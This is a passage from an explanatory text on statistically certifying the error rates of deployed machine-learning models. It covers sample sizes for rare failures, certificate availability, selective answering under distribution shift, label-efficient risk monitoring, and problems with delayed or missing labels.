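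The 600 cases must be a random sample from the target. Six hundred video frames from a few drives would not qualify, and neither would 600 cases that users chose to report. The developer must also finalize the model before seeing the labels. Using the same cases to choose among several models requires a correction, like the one for the eight audit sizes.

### Rare failures

A margin of five percentage points is useless for a failure that should happen once in 10,000 cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n when no failures are observed, because ln 20 is about 3.

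| Labelled target cases | Hoeffding margin above the observed rate | Upper bound if there are no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 0.10 | 2.0% |
| 600 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.02 | 0.1% |

Showing with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in a million cases would take about three million cases with no failures. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases, so the test would then need about 4.7 million cases.

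A system that only just meets the requirement will almost always fail the test. If the tolerated failure rate is 0.1% and the true rate is just below it, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 cases is only about 5%. Even a system ten times safer than required has only a 74% chance of passing.

### How often a good model gets its certificate

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this chance of passing the "availability" of a certificate. They study models that answer only when a score is high enough and otherwise hand the case off. The certificate is an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the answered cases.

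Let c be the largest number of errors among n answered cases that still passes. If the true error rate is r, availability is the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and probability r is at most c. Given a guess at r, a developer can calculate this before collecting any labels.

Suppose the target error rate is 10%, the true rate is 5% and the developer accepts a 5% chance of a wrong certificate. The developer then needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of passing. If the developer wants separate certificates for 50 groups, such as 50 types of customer request, and still accepts a 5% chance that any of them is wrong, each group needs 450 cases, or 22,500 in total.

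The distance between the true error rate and the limit matters much more. With 50 groups and a true error rate of 9%, each group needs 13,407 cases. A model with that error rate meets the requirement, but few developers could collect enough cases to prove it.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit with language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a support ticket. Their system answers only if its estimated risk is below a threshold, which it certifies with 90% confidence on 400 labelled source items. Depending on the threshold, the model answered between 60 and 350 of these items. For a 5% error limit, the exact test allows no errors in 60 answers and at most 11 in 350. In five of six training runs, no threshold passed, so the system answered nothing. Saeed and colleagues rightly call the absence of violations in these runs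 vacuous, since a system that gives no answers cannot exceed the 5% limit.

In one of those five runs, the strictest threshold failed and ended the sequence, although looser ones would have passed. A very strict threshold leaves few answered cases, so it can fail for lack of data even if the model made no mistakes. The starting point of the grid audit has the same problem.

With a 10% limit, the system answered 33% of shifted inputs with the smaller of two models and 60% with the larger. It exceeded the limit in four of 27 tests with the smaller model and six of 27 with the larger. This can happen because a certificate based on source labels doesn't cover new kinds of input.

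Saeed and colleagues then retrained the models on new tasks and certified a threshold for each task on 160 fresh labelled items. This worked for one set of chatbot requests, where the two models answered 45% and 67% of test items with error rates of 4.5% and 3.5%. On financial news, the smaller model answered five of 400 test items and got two wrong, while the larger answered 22 of 300 and got six wrong.

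Those few answers are very unlikely to have come from a valid threshold for financial news. Passing at a 10% limit requires at least 22 answered items without an error, or 14% of the 160. The system first decides which task an input belongs to, so it may have applied another task's looser threshold. A certificate for each group is useful only if the system assigns new cases to the right group.

### When the labels change and the inputs don't

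Priye and colleagues also simulated concept shift on chatbot requests. They left the inputs alone and turned a chosen share of the classifier's confident, correct answers into errors. Reweighting the source data to match the new inputs can't help here, because the inputs haven't changed.

Recalibrating on freshly labelled target data helped when the share was 5%. It brought precision, the fraction of answers that were correct, to 91.3%, above the required 90%, but the system then answered only 52% of requests, roughly half as many as before. When the share was 10%, the system could not certify any threshold and stopped answering. This refusal was sensible because about a tenth of even the most confident answers were now wrong, so no threshold could keep the error rate safely below the 10% limit.

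The change is harder to detect when few labels are available. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% shift in only 11.3% of runs over 2,000 probes. The model keeps answering until the monitor raises an alarm, so users would have received many of the wrong answers by then.

Some shifts need fewer labels because they can be detected in unlabeled data. In another test, 30% of requests were outside the chatbot's range, and precision under the old threshold fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact new proportions restored precision to 93.5%, with 46% of requests answered. With estimated proportions, the chatbot answered 69% of requests, but precision reached only 86.7%, below the requirement. Saeed and colleagues found that monitors of confidence and input distance missed nearly all changes in class frequencies, while a simple test on the frequencies of the model's own answers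 detected 95% to 99% of the complete shifts. That test needs no labels, but it can't establish whether the change is harmful.

### Late, costly and missing labels

The grid audit works in real time because a computer produces the labels. A full calculation takes about 12 milliseconds on the 300-point grid, and the audit cuts a complete check from about three seconds to 0.8 seconds. A bank that predicts defaults over the next year has to wait a year for its labels, so its 600 labelled cases always describe last year's applicants. The guarantee covers only the population the sample came from, so a deployer whose population keeps changing has to keep collecting new labels.

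For tasks that need an expert, such as reading scans, the main obstacle is cost. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of true labels by adding synthetic ones from a second model. The idea behind the method is to estimate the error rate as

average error according to synthetic labels, over many unlabelled inputs + average of (true error − synthetic error), over the labelled inputs.

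The second term corrects the bias of the synthetic labels, so the estimate is right on average even if they are poor. Good synthetic labels make it more precise. Suppose the model's error rate is 20%, the synthetic labels misjudge whether its answer is correct in 5% of cases, and unlabelled inputs are unlimited. The variance of the estimate is then at most 0.05/n instead of 0.16/n, so 100 true labels combined with synthetic ones give at least the precision of 320 true labels alone. The suitability filter's margin correction has the same form, with the regression's estimates in place of synthetic labels. A confidence interval for this sum would account for the sampling error that the filter ignores.

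Zhang and colleagues use the method in a monitor that raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current error rate exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a tolerance. This limits false alarms without assumptions about the data, however often one checks. A gate that permits use would instead need an upper bound on the current error rate.

For some decisions, the labels never become available. A lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so its labelled cases come only from the people its model approved. To get some of the missing labels, it could approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject and accept some extra defaults. But if a model's warning leads a hospital's doctors to treat a patient who then survives, nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment, and withholding it to find out would be unethical.
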